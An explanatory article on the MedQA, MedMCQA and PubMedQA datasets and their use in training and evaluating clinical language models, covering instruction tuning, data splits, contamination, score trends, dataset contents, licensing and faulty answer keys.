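# Medical exam and research question-answering datasets as training data for clinical language models

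## What is instruction tuning, and why are exam questions used for it?

MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA are public collections of medical questions with answers. MedQA comes from medical licensing exams (its English part from the United States), MedMCQA from Indian medical entrance exams, and PubMedQA from the abstracts of biomedical research papers. Researchers use all three to measure how well language models answer medical questions. Developers also train models on them, usually to make a general-purpose model more useful in medicine.

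Many of the exam questions open with a vignette, a short patient story. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced MedQA, includes one about a 27-year-old man with pain when urinating. He had unprotected sex on a recent trip, his urine contains white blood cells, and a urine culture grows nothing. The question asks for the most likely cause and offers four options: chlamydia, lupus, the tuberculosis bacterium and the syphilis bacterium. The answer key, the option the dataset records as correct, is chlamydia.

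### Pretraining and instruction tuning

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of one) that might come next. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters. PaLM, a Google model from 2022, has 540 billion of them. During pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of general text and adjust the parameters slightly at each position to make the token that actually came next more probable. For a text of tokens x₁ to x_T, this means lowering the sum −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). This is called self-supervision because the text itself supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022) names Wikipedia and BooksCorpus as typical sources of pretraining text.

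Some of that text is medical, so a pretrained model learns a good deal of medicine. But it responds to a prompt by continuing the text. Given the case of the 27-year-old and the line asking for the most likely cause, it may well produce a list of options or a second case, because those tend to follow on a web page of exam questions.

Instruction tuning is further training on pairs of a request and a desired response, called the target response. The training objective is nearly the same as in pretraining, except that developers usually compute the loss only on the response, so for a request x and a response y, training lowers −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁). After enough pairs, the model answers the question it is given, in the same form as the target responses. It may also learn some facts it lacked if the target responses contain them. An accuracy score alone cannot distinguish learning how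 to answer from learning new facts.

Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023) built Google's Med-PaLM 2, for example, by tuning PaLM 2, which Google had already pretrained. As described in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, they used 10,178 questions from MedQA, 182,822 from MedMCQA, and 64 consumer health questions from three other sets. They sampled the consumer health questions at a rate far above their share of the total.

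Prompting, unlike instruction tuning, leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The user only puts directions or worked examples before the question. Prompting contributed a lot to several of the best-known MedQA scores.

### Training splits and test splits

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed scoring rule, so anyone can compare a new model's results with those of older ones. Dataset makers divide the questions into splits to keep training separate from testing. Developers train on the training split, use a development or validation split to make choices such as which settings to use or which version to keep, and are supposed to use the test split only to report a score.

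For MedQA, Jin and colleagues removed duplicates and split the questions at random, with about 80% for training and 10% each for development and test. The English set has 10,178 training, 1,272 development and 1,273 test questions. Later papers sometimes use the split names differently. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, for example, list a "development set" of 11,450 questions, which combines the training and development splits. The answers to MedMCQA's test split were never published, and it is scored only through a leaderboard, so outside evaluators such as Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, use the validation split instead.

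Testing a model on held-out questions guards against mistaking its memory of the training questions for ability, but not against much else. MedQA was split at random, so its 1,273 test questions come from the same sources as its 10,178 training questions and share their style and phrasing. A model trained on those training questions has therefore had thorough practice at the kind of question in the test.

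### Why exam questions

Exam questions are used mostly because they were already available. Jin and colleagues collected MedQA from real exams and mock tests, all "freely accessible online". Because of copyright, they deleted one wrong option from each US question and shuffled the rest, citing fair use. MedQA had 61,097 questions across its US, mainland Chinese and Taiwanese parts, of which 12,723 were in English. This was far more than researchers had before. An earlier project on the English-language exam had released only 454 questions to the public, and the hand-made sets of consumer health questions that existed in 2020 held a few hundred items each.

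The questions also came with answers chosen by the exam writers, so the dataset makers didn't have to hire doctors to label them. Good labels for free-text medical answers are much harder to find. Some consumer question sets include long reference answers, but Singhal, Azizi and colleagues chose not to use them as a standard because many came from automated tools or from people without clinical training, such as librarians. Instead, they asked clinicians to write new answers to a subset of the questions.

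Exam-style questions can also be scored automatically, by a program that compares one letter with another. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) put all 1,273 test questions to 28 model configurations and repeated some of the runs, which gave 68,742 scored outcomes without any grading by physicians. By contrast, for the long-form part of the Med-PaLM 2 study, Singhal, Tu and colleagues drew on 15 physicians and had at least three raters judge each answer separately. Free-text and multi-turn tests are more realistic, as *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) acknowledges, but they are hard to run at scale because they rely on expert annotation. Language models can do part of the grading, though in medicine experts still have to oversee them.

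Privacy is the remaining reason, and for hospitals probably the biggest. Health records generally cannot leave an institution's control, as Nananukul and Kejriwal note, so they cannot be posted on a public website for others to train on. The man with chlamydia was invented for an exam, so his case can be shared freely. PubMedQA has the same conveniences, although it is not an exam, because its material is published research and its answers are "yes", "no" or "maybe".

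Exam questions are still used for training. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (KMed Team, NAVER, November 2026) describes a medical model meant to run on a hospital's own hardware. The team trained parts of it on about 9,300 MedQA questions and 15,500 MedMCQA questions, rewarding answers that matched the key. Open conversation with patients and clinicians has no answer key, so training for it took more work. The team had to simulate the consultations and have another company's model write both 50,000 target responses and lists of grading criteria.

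### The same questions teach and test

A drawback of training on exam questions is that the same datasets are also used for testing, often within one paper, because the properties that make them good training data also make them a good benchmark. Singhal, Tu and colleagues tuned Med-PaLM 2 on MedQA's training split and reported its accuracy on MedQA's test split. The KMed Team also trained on MedQA questions and included MedQA among its tests.

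This is an ordinary and legitimate practice in machine learning, but it makes the score harder to interpret. Singhal, Tu and colleagues also tuned a variant of Med-PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions alone, and it did better than the main version on the multiple-choice benchmarks. The variant may have had more medical knowledge to draw on, or it may have been better at answering multiple-choice questions, a narrower skill of no obvious use to a patient.

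The splits are also less separate than they look. The questions are on the open web, and pretraining data includes much of the open web, so a model may have seen test questions before any medical tuning began, a problem called contamination. Evaluators sometimes mix the splits themselves. Vals AI, a company that runs public leaderboards for language models, uses 2,000 randomly selected questions from the dataset for its *MedQA* leaderboard. The English test split has only 1,273 questions, so at least 727 of the 2,000 must come from the training and development splits. A model tuned on MedQA in the normal, legitimate way would have seen many of those questions with their answers.

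### MedQA scores since 2020

The best method that Jin and colleagues tried in 2020 answered 36.7% of the English questions correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. A retriever searched 18 medical textbooks for relevant paragraphs, and a reader, built on a small pretrained model, used them to choose an option. Two medical experts checked 100 questions and found enough evidence in the textbooks to answer 88% of them. Jin and colleagues blamed the low score on the retriever, which could not connect one finding to the next.

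The big improvement came from using a larger model. In 2022 Singhal, Azizi and colleagues reported 67.6% for Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM. This was more than 17 points above the previous best and above the 60% commonly quoted as the exam's pass mark. Flan-PaLM had no textbooks to search, but it was helped by prompts containing worked examples with step-by-step reasoning and by a vote over several sampled answers.

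Med-PaLM 2 reached 86.5% in 2023. Singhal, Tu and colleagues combined medical tuning with a better starting model and a new prompting method, in which the model drafts several answers and then refines them, so the score can't be credited to the tuning alone. They also cite 86.1% for GPT-4-base, the pretrained version of OpenAI's GPT-4, which had no medical tuning. The two systems differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but the 0.4-point gap is a reason to doubt that tuning on exam questions accounts for most of Med-PaLM 2's performance.

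By April 2026, Vals AI had archived its MedQA leaderboard as saturated, meaning that scores were so close to the ceiling that the benchmark no longer separated good models from better ones. OpenAI's o1 led with 96.52%, followed by GPT 5.1 with 96.38% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 96.37%. That a model from 2024 still led is another sign of saturation. The top nine models were within half a point of each other, or ten questions out of 2,000, while the sampling error on each score was roughly 0.8 points either way. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM MedQA* page, which covers a 1,000-question version, also marks it as saturated.

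In October 2026, Freyer and colleagues tested 15 configurations of text-generating models on the full MedQA test split, using the original answer keys. Scores ranged from 78.32% to 96.86%, and the best configuration missed 40 questions. A month earlier, Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, had reported a score of 100% for Darwin, a model from the medical search company OpenEvidence. According to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*, Darwin answered all 660 questions in the company's MedQA evaluation correctly, and three general-purpose models scored between 99.1% and 99.7%, missing two to six questions each. These scores are not directly comparable with the 96.86%, because 660 questions is only about half the size of the test split.

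Scores from different testers often differ by more than that. Vals AI lists Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at 43.30%, but Nananukul and Kejriwal tested 14 models, including Maverick, and all of them scored at least 67.5% on MedQA. Cohere's Command R+ has 2.65% on the Vals AI leaderboard, which is so far below guessing that a lack of medical knowledge cannot explain it. Vals AI noted that the model struggled with the required answer format and sometimes left out the letter of its choice. A MedQA score therefore measures both medical knowledge and the ability to answer in the expected form, and instruction tuning on exam questions trains both.

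The best MedMCQA score rose from Flan-PaLM's 57.6% in 2022 to 83.8% in tests by Nananukul and Kejriwal, who used a sample of 1,000 questions. In the same comparison, the PubMedQA score rose only from 79.0% to 81.6%, a small gain for four years in which language models improved in most other ways.

An early result from Google suggests that an exam score can miss changes that matter a great deal to patients. Google made Med-PaLM, the predecessor of Med-PaLM 2, by lightly tuning Flan-PaLM on a handful of examples. It scored 67.2% on MedQA, about the same as Flan-PaLM's 67.6%. But when Singhal, Azizi and colleagues had clinicians judge both models' long answers to consumer questions, the clinicians found 92.6% of Med-PaLM's answers in line with scientific consensus, compared with 61.9% of Flan-PaLM's.

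What does a high score on these datasets show about a model's medical competence? And how does training on exam questions affect a model, both on exams and in the work that exams are supposed to represent?

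## What do MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA contain?

The three datasets differ more than their shared use suggests. The English part of MedQA consists almost entirely of patient cases, while MedMCQA is mostly short factual questions. PubMedQA's questions are about the findings of individual research papers, and answering them depends more on reading comprehension than on medical knowledge.

*Biomedical Question Answering* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, sorts medical questions by who asks them and why. Doctors ask clinical questions to make decisions about patients, and the public asks consumer questions to get advice. Scientific questions, the group PubMedQA belongs to, are about findings in the literature. Exam questions are an odd group, because the person who sets one already knows the answer. Jin, Yuan and colleagues called the real utility of answering them "still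 questionable", at a time when the best system got little more than a third of the English MedQA right. (Qiao Jin, the survey's first author, also led the work on PubMedQA. Di Jin, who led the work on MedQA, is a different person.)

### MedQA

MedQA has 12,723 questions in English, 34,251 in simplified Chinese from mainland China and 14,123 in traditional Chinese from Taiwan. The mainland Chinese part has 27,400 training questions, well over twice as many as the English part. In later papers, "MedQA" usually means the English part alone.

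Di Jin and colleagues scraped MedQA's English questions from Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio, three websites that help students prepare for the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). They do not say how much of the material comes from real rather than mock exams. Given the sources, most of the English part is probably practice material in the style of the exam, although people often call it "USMLE questions". The mainland Chinese questions also came from a website with a question bank. Only the Taiwanese questions came straight from an official source, the government's exam website, as PDF files that the team converted to text.

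Each MedQA item consists of a question, its options and the correct answer, with no explanation. The dataset comes with medical textbooks instead, because systems were expected to look up the answers.

Some questions ask for a single fact, such as which symptom belongs to schizophrenia. Others describe a patient and ask for the likely diagnosis, the best treatment, the next test, the underlying mechanism or the probable outcome. Di Jin and colleagues took a random sample of 100 questions from each part and found that patient cases made up 98% of the English sample, 25% of the mainland Chinese one and 31% of the Taiwanese one. The English questions are correspondingly long, averaging 117 tokens and reaching 530.

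One of these cases describes a 57-year-old man who has been falling more and more often for two months because his right arm and leg have grown weak. His forearm muscles have wasted, and the reflexes in that arm are poor. His leg is stiff and shows a reflex that healthy adults lack. He has well-controlled high blood pressure, and some of his relatives have had vague muscle or joint problems. The question asks which of five options is associated with the cause of his symptoms: two variants of immune-system genes, mutations in two other genes, or a viral infection.

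To answer, a reader has to notice that the arm shows damage to the nerve cells that run from the spinal cord to the muscles, while the leg shows damage to those that run from the brain to the spinal cord. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) damages both. The reader then has to recall that mutations in a gene called SOD1 cause some inherited cases of ALS, so a SOD1 mutation is the right answer. The question never mentions ALS, so looking up its words in a textbook does not lead to the gene. The reader also has to ignore the man's blood pressure, which is irrelevant. But the exam writer has already chosen which findings to report, so the reader doesn't have to work out what to ask the man or what to examine.

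The difference between factual questions and patient cases shows up in the early results. In 2020, the best system for the mainland Chinese questions got 70.1% right, and the best for the English questions got 36.7%. Two doctors checked the 25 textbook paragraphs that the search program had ranked highest for each of 100 questions. The paragraphs contained everything needed to answer 75% of the mainland Chinese questions and 24% of the English ones. This comparison is loose because the two parts also differ in language and textbooks. But within the mainland Chinese part, the figure was 83% for factual questions and 52% for patient cases, which suggests that answers to patient cases are harder to look up.

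### MedMCQA

*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) contains 193,155 questions, about 15 times as many as the English part of MedQA. The questions are for AIIMS PG and NEET PG, two exams that Indian medical graduates take to enter postgraduate training. They cover about 2,400 topics in 21 subjects, from anatomy to psychiatry.

Pal and colleagues split MedMCQA by exam because questions tend to recur in the same exam from year to year, so a random split would put near-copies of the test questions into the training data. The 182,822 training questions come from mock tests and online test series, gathered from websites and books. The 4,183 development questions come from real NEET PG exams since 2001, and the 6,150 test questions come from real AIIMS PG exams since 1991.

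They also compared every pair of questions by Levenshtein distance, the fewest single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. They dropped any development or test question that was more than 90% similar to another question. This separates the questions more strictly than MedQA's random split, although a thoroughly reworded question about the same fact would still pass.

Most published MedMCQA scores are for the 4,183 NEET PG questions, because the answers to the test split are secret. Pal and colleagues thought the AIIMS PG questions were harder because they use a larger vocabulary. That is weak evidence, since there are about 50% more AIIMS PG questions, and a larger set tends to contain more distinct words. The team's best model also scored higher on the AIIMS PG questions (47%) than on the NEET PG ones (43%).

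The team removed questions that relied on images or tables so that every item could be answered from its text. They also removed questions that did not have exactly four options and those containing certain words, including "graph", "map" and "India". Excluding "India" presumably removed questions about maps and national statistics, but it also means the dataset probably covers India's disease patterns and health programmes less than the Indian exams it came from. The team then ran the text through the proofreading program Grammarly and accepted its suggestions under human supervision, so the wording sometimes differs from the original exam.

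Most questions are very short, with an average of 13 tokens, about a ninth of the English MedQA average. One asks which nerve is involved in meralgia paraesthetica, a condition that causes burning and numbness on the outer thigh. The options are four nerves of the leg, and the answer is the lateral cutaneous nerve of the thigh. There is no patient to interpret. The reader needs to know one association, and knowing it is enough. (A reader who knows some Greek could narrow it down, since "meralgia" means thigh pain and two of the options contain the word "thigh".)

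Some items do describe a patient, but briefly. In one, a ten-year-old has been having seizures for 50 minutes, and the question asks for the treatment of choice, which is diazepam. The reader has to recognise the emergency and know which drug to give first. Among the quarter of development questions that were sorted by answer type, 22% of the answers were drug names, 19% were procedures or treatments, and 11% were quantities such as doses.

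These short questions may be closer than MedQA's cases to what doctors look up. Jin, Yuan and colleagues cite research in which the most common clinical question was which drug to choose for a given condition, at 11% of the total. Questions about the cause of a symptom, the right test for a situation and the dose of a drug came next, at 7% to 8% each. Most of the common types were not about a particular patient. However, a doctor asking such a question has usually already worked out what the patient has, which is the skill MedQA tests.

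MedMCQA's items also come with written explanations of the answer, which MedQA lacks. The explanations average 66 tokens, with some over 3,000, and are an obvious source of target responses for training. The quality of the items varies. One of the ten sample questions in the paper lists the same drug three times among its four options.

### PubMedQA

Researchers often put a question in the title of a paper and answer it at the end of the abstract. Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019) built the *PubMedQA* dataset from such papers. They found about 760,000 papers with a question as the title in PubMed, a search engine for biomedical literature. Around 120,000 of these had a structured abstract, divided into labelled parts such as methods, results and conclusions.

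One such paper asks whether taking statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol, before coronary bypass surgery reduces atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, after it. The paper became a PubMedQA item in four steps:

1. The title became the question.
2. The abstract without its conclusion became the context. In this case, it reports that 16% of the patients on statins developed atrial fibrillation, compared with 33% of the others.
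3. The conclusion became the "long answer". It states that statins before surgery seem to reduce atrial fibrillation.
4. Human annotators summed up the answer with a label of "yes", "no" or "maybe". Here they chose "yes".

Only 1,000 items went through the fourth step. Two medical students did the labelling. They first discarded 1,091 of the 2,173 titles they looked at, because a title such as "what is missing?" has no yes-or-no answer. For each remaining item, the first annotator read everything, including the conclusion, and the second read only the question and the context. If they chose the same label, it became final. Otherwise, they discussed the item and dropped it if they still couldn't agree.

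A second subset has 61,200 items with the same structure but no label. The team built it with a simple filter that removes titles that start with words such as "what" or "which" or ask the reader to choose between several things. The filter's results for which titles had a yes-or-no answer matched the first annotator's over 93% of the time.

The third and largest subset has 211,300 artificial items, which a program generated from paper titles. The team chose titles that are statements, with a noun phrase followed by a verb in the present tense. The program turned each title into a question by moving or adding a word such as "is" or "do". It labelled the answer from the title's grammar alone, using "no" if the verb was negative and "yes" otherwise. For example, one title states that liver grafts from selected older donors do not have significantly more of a certain kind of injury. The program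 produced a question asking whether they do, with the answer "no".

Researchers seldom announce a negative result in a title, so 92.8% of the artificial labels are "yes" and 7.2% are "no". The rule cannot produce a "maybe" label. Training on the artificially labelled items first still helped BioBERT, a small language model with extra pretraining on biomedical papers. It scored 66.9% on the test questions, compared with 57.0% after training on expert-labelled items alone.

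Of the 1,000 expert-labelled items, 500 form the test set. The other 500 are used for ten-fold cross-validation, with 450 for training and 50 for development in each fold. Training on many thousands of PubMedQA examples therefore means using mostly artificial items or adding labels to the unlabelled ones.

### What a PubMedQA label means

The "yes" in the statin example means that this paper's results pointed to yes. Jin, Dhingra and colleagues explain in their annotation rules that, strictly speaking, almost every research question deserves a "maybe", because there are always conditions under which the claim fails. Labeling questions that way would make the task trivial, so the annotators answered according to the paper in front of them. They chose "yes" if a treated group did significantly better than a comparison group, and "no" if there was no significant difference. They reserved "maybe"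 for papers in which the answer depends on stated conditions, and for titles that ask about several things with different answers.

The context of the statin item gives two percentages, 16% and 33%, and a p-value of 0.005, which means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large. To answer the question, the reader has to see which group did better and that the difference is significant, but doesn't need to know what a statin is. In a sample of 200 expert-labelled items, 96.5% required some reasoning about quantities like these, and 57.5% required a comparison between groups. In 21%, the context gave only the numbers, without a phrase such as "significantly lower" to interpret them.

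The item is weak medical evidence, though. The study covers 221 operations at one hospital and, as far as the abstract shows, did not assign patients to statins at random. If a large randomised trial found no benefit, the label would stay "yes", because it records only what this abstract concluded. Two papers that disagree could produce two items with nearly the same question and opposite labels, both correct under the labelling rules. A "no" label also doesn't distinguish a small study, which can easily miss a real effect, from a large one that ruled the effect out.

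A PubMedQA score mostly measures how well a model reads an abstract. A model that answers from its knowledge of the whole literature may lose points for doing so. If a developer trains a model on the labels without the abstracts, the model can learn the result of one study as if it were a general fact.

PubMedQA has two test settings. In the standard "reasoning-required" setting, the model receives the question and the context, and must infer the conclusion from the results. In the "reasoning-free" setting, it receives the question and the conclusion, which usually states the answer outright. The team measured human performance by comparing each annotator's first choice with the final label. One annotator, working without the conclusion, was right on 78.0% of the test items, and one other, working with it, was right on 90.4%.

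In the expert-labelled set, 55.2% of the answers are "yes", 33.8% are "no" and 11.0% are "maybe", so a program that always answers "yes" is right 55.2% of the time. The team therefore also reported macro-F1, which gives the three labels equal weight. For each label, precision P is the share of the model's predictions of that label that are correct, and recall R is the share of the items with that label that the model finds. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), and macro-F1 is the average of the three F1 values. A program that always answers "yes" has P = 0.552 and R = 1 for that label, which gives an F1 of 0.71. Its F1 for the other two labels is zero, so its macro-F1 is only 23.7%. The annotator who worked without the conclusion scored 72.2% on this measure. The best system of 2019 scored 52.7%, although its accuracy of 68.1% was much closer to the annotator's. Most later papers report only accuracy, which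 makes it easy to overlook how a model handles "maybe".

The human scores may also explain why the best PubMedQA accuracy rose by less than three points between 2022 and 2026. Even an annotator who could read the conclusion disagreed with the final label on almost one item in ten, and the choice between "yes" and "maybe" is often subjective. Models that score around 80% may therefore have little room to improve except by matching how two particular annotators tend to label.

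Recent results fit this explanation. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apertus-8B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, scored 52.1% on MedQA, while Google's medical model MedGemma-27B scored 87.4%. On PubMedQA they scored 74.3% and 77.6%. PubMedQA has only 500 test questions, which gives each of these scores a margin of error of nearly four points either way, so the test barely distinguishes the two models.

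### The three sets compared

The table covers only the English part of MedQA. The last row gives the score of the best system in the paper that introduced each dataset.

| | MedQA (English) | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | US exam-preparation websites | Indian mock tests and past entrance exams | Abstracts in PubMed |
| Size | 12,723 | 193,155 | 1,000 expert-labelled, 61,200 unlabelled, 211,300 artificial |
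| Training / development / test | 10,178 / 1,272 / 1,273 | 182,822 / 4,183 / 6,150 | 500 for training and development, 500 for test (expert-labelled items) |
| Basis of the split | Random | By exam | Random |
| Possible answers | Four options | Four options | Yes, no, maybe |
| Average question length (words or tokens) | 117 | 13 | 14, plus 239 of context |
| Extra material | Textbooks | Explanations | The abstract's conclusion |
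| Typical demand | Interpret a case, then recall a fact about it | Recall a fact | Read study results |
| First best score | 36.7% | 47% | 68.1% |

If a developer pools the training questions of MedQA and MedMCQA, about 95% of them come from MedMCQA, so the typical example is a one-line factual question. If PubMedQA were added, its expert-labelled part would make up a very small share of the pool, while its artificial part would be larger than MedQA and MedMCQA combined.

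### Related datasets

HEAD-QA (Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2019) is one of several other collections that often appear beside these three. It contains 6,765 questions from the 2013 to 2017 exams that Spanish graduates take to enter specialist training in medicine, nursing, pharmacy, psychology, biology and chemistry. The questions are in Spanish with an English translation. According to *Interpretable Multi-Step Reasoning with Knowledge Extraction on Complex Healthcare Question Answering* (2020), 2,657 are for training and 1,366 for development, which leaves 2,742 for testing. These counts match the exams of 2013–14, 2015 and 2016–17 respectively, so models are tested on newer exams than the ones they were trained on.

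*HEAD-QA v2* (Correa-Guillén, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares, 2025) extended the collection to 2022, bringing it to 12,751 questions, though only 2,156 of these come from the exam for doctors. The questions and answers come from Spain's health ministry. The dataset excludes questions that have no official answer because candidates disputed them or the ministry withdrew them. Its answer keys are therefore official, unlike those in MedQA's English part.

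AfriMed-QA is newer and contains more than exam questions. Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues (2024) paid 621 contributors from 16 African countries to write questions, and told the clinicians among them to use only African sources and avoid US exam-preparation material. Of the 15,275 items, 4,039 are multiple-choice questions, 1,236 ask for a short written answer, and 10,000 are questions of the kind a patient might ask. GPT-4o, the best of the 30 models tested, got 79% of the expert-written multiple-choice questions right, almost nine points less than it scored on MedQA. To explain the gap, Olatunji and colleagues point to regional differences in disease patterns, in how late patients seek care and in which drugs are available. The AfriMed-QA questions may also be harder, since nobody matched the two sets for difficulty.

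Many evaluations also include a few medical subjects from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a general test with 15,908 multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects. The medical subjects include clinical knowledge, genetics and anatomy. Developers mostly use them for testing, to check whether a gain on MedQA carries over to questions from other sources.

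### Copyright and licences

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues list MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the material as long as they keep the licence notice. But people can only license rights they hold, and the teams that compiled these datasets did not write most of the text in them.

MedQA's English questions come from the websites of exam-preparation companies. Di Jin and colleagues relied on fair use, a defence in US copyright law that courts weigh case by case. Fair use may well protect researchers who copy questions for a study, but it does not make them the owners of the questions, and it may not protect a company that trains a commercial product on them. For MedMCQA, Pal and colleagues took their training questions from "open websites and books" and describe no agreement with the publishers. PubMedQA's text comes from journal abstracts,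 whose copyright generally belongs to the journals or the researchers, and the dataset's makers added the labels.

AfriMed-QA has a cleaner origin, because its makers paid people to write for it, but its licence is unclear. The 2024 paper gives a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use and requires anyone who adapts the material to share the result on the same terms. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues list a licence that requires only attribution, and advise others to check it again before redistributing the data.

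Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues drew on 14,192 clinical guidelines from hospitals, health agencies and medical societies for their training data. Many of the guidelines' licences do not allow redistribution, so the team withheld the texts and published the questions that a language model had generated from them, along with a list of the sources and the code for collecting them.

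## How many of the questions and answer keys are faulty?

The answer keys in MedQA and MedMCQA come from the same websites and books as the questions, and some are wrong. Other questions are missing a picture, have two good answers, or rely on outdated medical advice. The best count is for MedQA's test split, where physicians found about 7% of the questions unfit for testing, including about 3% with a wrong key. No comparable count seems to exist for MedMCQA or PubMedQA.

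### Kinds of fault

For *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a practising physician read samples from MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and CareQA (questions from Spanish healthcare exams). The paper gives examples of faults but no totals, so the review doesn't show how common they are.

Missing material is the easiest fault to spot. One MedQA question describes a 23-year-old woman who is embarrassed about her nails, refers to a photograph of them, and asks what else the doctor is likely to find. Another describes a 63-year-old man with chest pain, refers to an electrocardiogram, and asks what to do next. MedQA contains only text, so both images are missing. The physician considered both questions unanswerable, but the second may still be answerable because its text gives a fast, irregular pulse and very low blood pressure. These suggest a dangerous heart rhythm that doctors usually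 treat with an electric shock.

Garbled text is common among the MedMCQA examples. One question, presumably about short women in their first pregnancy, begins "Sho structured primi gravida" and offers four heights in centimetres. Another asks for the right blade angle for cleaning teeth, but its four options are just the letters A to D. In PubMedQA, the physician found malformed questions, such as one that starts "Do a critical analysis of". The program that turned paper titles into questions seems to have produced these, so they probably affect the artificial training items more than the 500 test questions.

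A MedMCQA question about HIV has three correct answers among its four options: it crosses from the blood into the brain, it is an RNA virus, and dilute hydrogen peroxide inhibits it. The fourth option, that it withstands heat, is false. Perhaps the original question asked for the false option.

Wrong keys are harder to establish, because someone has to overrule the exam writer. A CareQA question describes a man with severe pneumonia who works on a pig farm. His doctors want to cover MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, and the test-taker must choose which drug to give on its own. Ceftaroline is the only one of the four options that works against MRSA, so it must be the expected answer. The physician judged such treatment inappropriate, citing a 2019 guideline. If the physician is right, all four options are wrong, including the keyed answer.

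Some answer keys were once correct but are now out of date. For thyroid cancer that has invaded nearby tissue and that surgeons cannot remove, American guidelines used to call for whole-body imaging with radioactive iodine, but they now put immediate radiotherapy or drug treatment first (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026, *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*). A model that gave the current answer to an old question with imaging as its key would be marked wrong.

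Huang and colleagues measured the effect of outdated answer keys on MedGUIDE, an older benchmark based on cancer guidelines. After they trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on current guidelines, its accuracy on MedGUIDE's liver cancer questions, where the guideline had not changed, rose from 63.1% to 82.1%. On questions about the most common type of lung cancer, where the answer key is largely out of date, its accuracy fell from 32.7% to 23.2%. But on newer cases of the same lung cancer with a current key, it rose from 44.8% to 58.4%. MedQA and MedMCQA probably contain outdated keys too, since MedMCQA's development questions go back to 2001, but the number is unknown.

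### The relabelling of MedQA's test questions

Saab, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, introduced Google's successor to Med-PaLM 2, Med-Gemini, which scored 91.1% on MedQA. To find out how much faulty questions contributed to the errors, the team recruited 18 US primary care physicians to review the whole test split. At least three of them independently rated each question. Each rating took a little over four minutes on average, for a total of at least 270 hours.

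The physicians rated each question in two steps:

1. They saw the question and the four options without the key. They selected every option they considered right. They also reported whether the question referred to something that was missing, such as a figure or a lab result, and whether having it would change their answer.
2. They then saw the key and could revise their answer.

Hiding the key at first matters because a physician who has seen it may not notice that a figure is missing. Showing it later gives a physician who picked a different option a chance to correct a possible mistake. Saab and colleagues counted a key as wrong only if the physician's final answer still left it out, and a question as ambiguous if that answer still included more than one option.

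The physicians often disagreed, so the team combined their votes. For each question, a program repeatedly drew a "committee" of three ratings at random, and the same rating could be drawn more than once. A committee rejected the question if the fault was marked in all three ratings under the unanimous rule, or in at least two under the majority rule.

The choice of rule makes a big difference. Suppose three physicians rate a question and only one reports a wrong key. The chance of drawing that physician's rating in all three draws is (1/3)³, or about 4%, so the unanimous rule almost always keeps the question. The chance of drawing it in at least two draws is 7/27, or about 26%, so the majority rule rejects the question about a quarter of the time.

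Under the unanimous rule, 3.8% of the questions lacked information, 2.9% had a wrong key and 0.7% were ambiguous, for a total of 7.4%, or about 94 of the 1,273 questions. Med-Gemini's accuracy on the remaining questions was 91.8%, only 0.7 points higher than on the full set. The majority rule removed up to 20.9% of the questions and raised the accuracy to 92.9%.

Removing the 94 faulty questions raised Med-Gemini's score only slightly because the model had already matched the key on roughly four out of five of them. It got about 113 questions wrong in the full test and about 97 wrong in the filtered one, where it scored 91.8%, so only about 17 of its errors were on the faulty questions. Some of these questions probably lacked only a picture that the model didn't need. On others, the model may have learned what exam writers tend to expect, or seen the question and its key before.

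The 2.9% figure for wrong keys could be too low or too high. The physicians' answers to a question overlapped by about 50% on average before they saw the key and about 75% afterwards. Some of them may have deferred to the key when they shouldn't have, which would hide wrong keys. They were also primary care physicians answering questions from many specialties, with no instruction to look anything up, so some of the keys they rejected may be right.

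Faulty questions are overrepresented among the ones a model gets wrong. They made up about 15% of Med-Gemini's errors, twice their share of the test. This is a problem for benchmarks built from questions that models get wrong. For *Medical Agents Bench for Complex Medical Reasoning*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2025) selected 862 questions from eight datasets that fewer than half of the tested models answered correctly. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 88.2% on the full MedQA test and 32.2% on the MedQA questions they selected.

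Shao and colleagues tested whether models had memorised the questions, and had four medical students rate how much reasoning 180 of them required. The hard questions needed more steps, so wrong keys can't explain all of the difficulty. But neither check shows that a key is right. If a key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked as incorrect, which makes the question look hard.

### Faulty keys in training data

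A wrong answer key does more harm in training data than in a test, because the model learns to give the wrong answer instead of only losing a point. Training sets are also too large for physicians to read, so Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used a language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, to check the keys in the training data for their MeditronFO models. It made up to eight attempts at each of 194,496 multiple-choice questions with human-made keys, and the team dropped a question if no answer matched the key.

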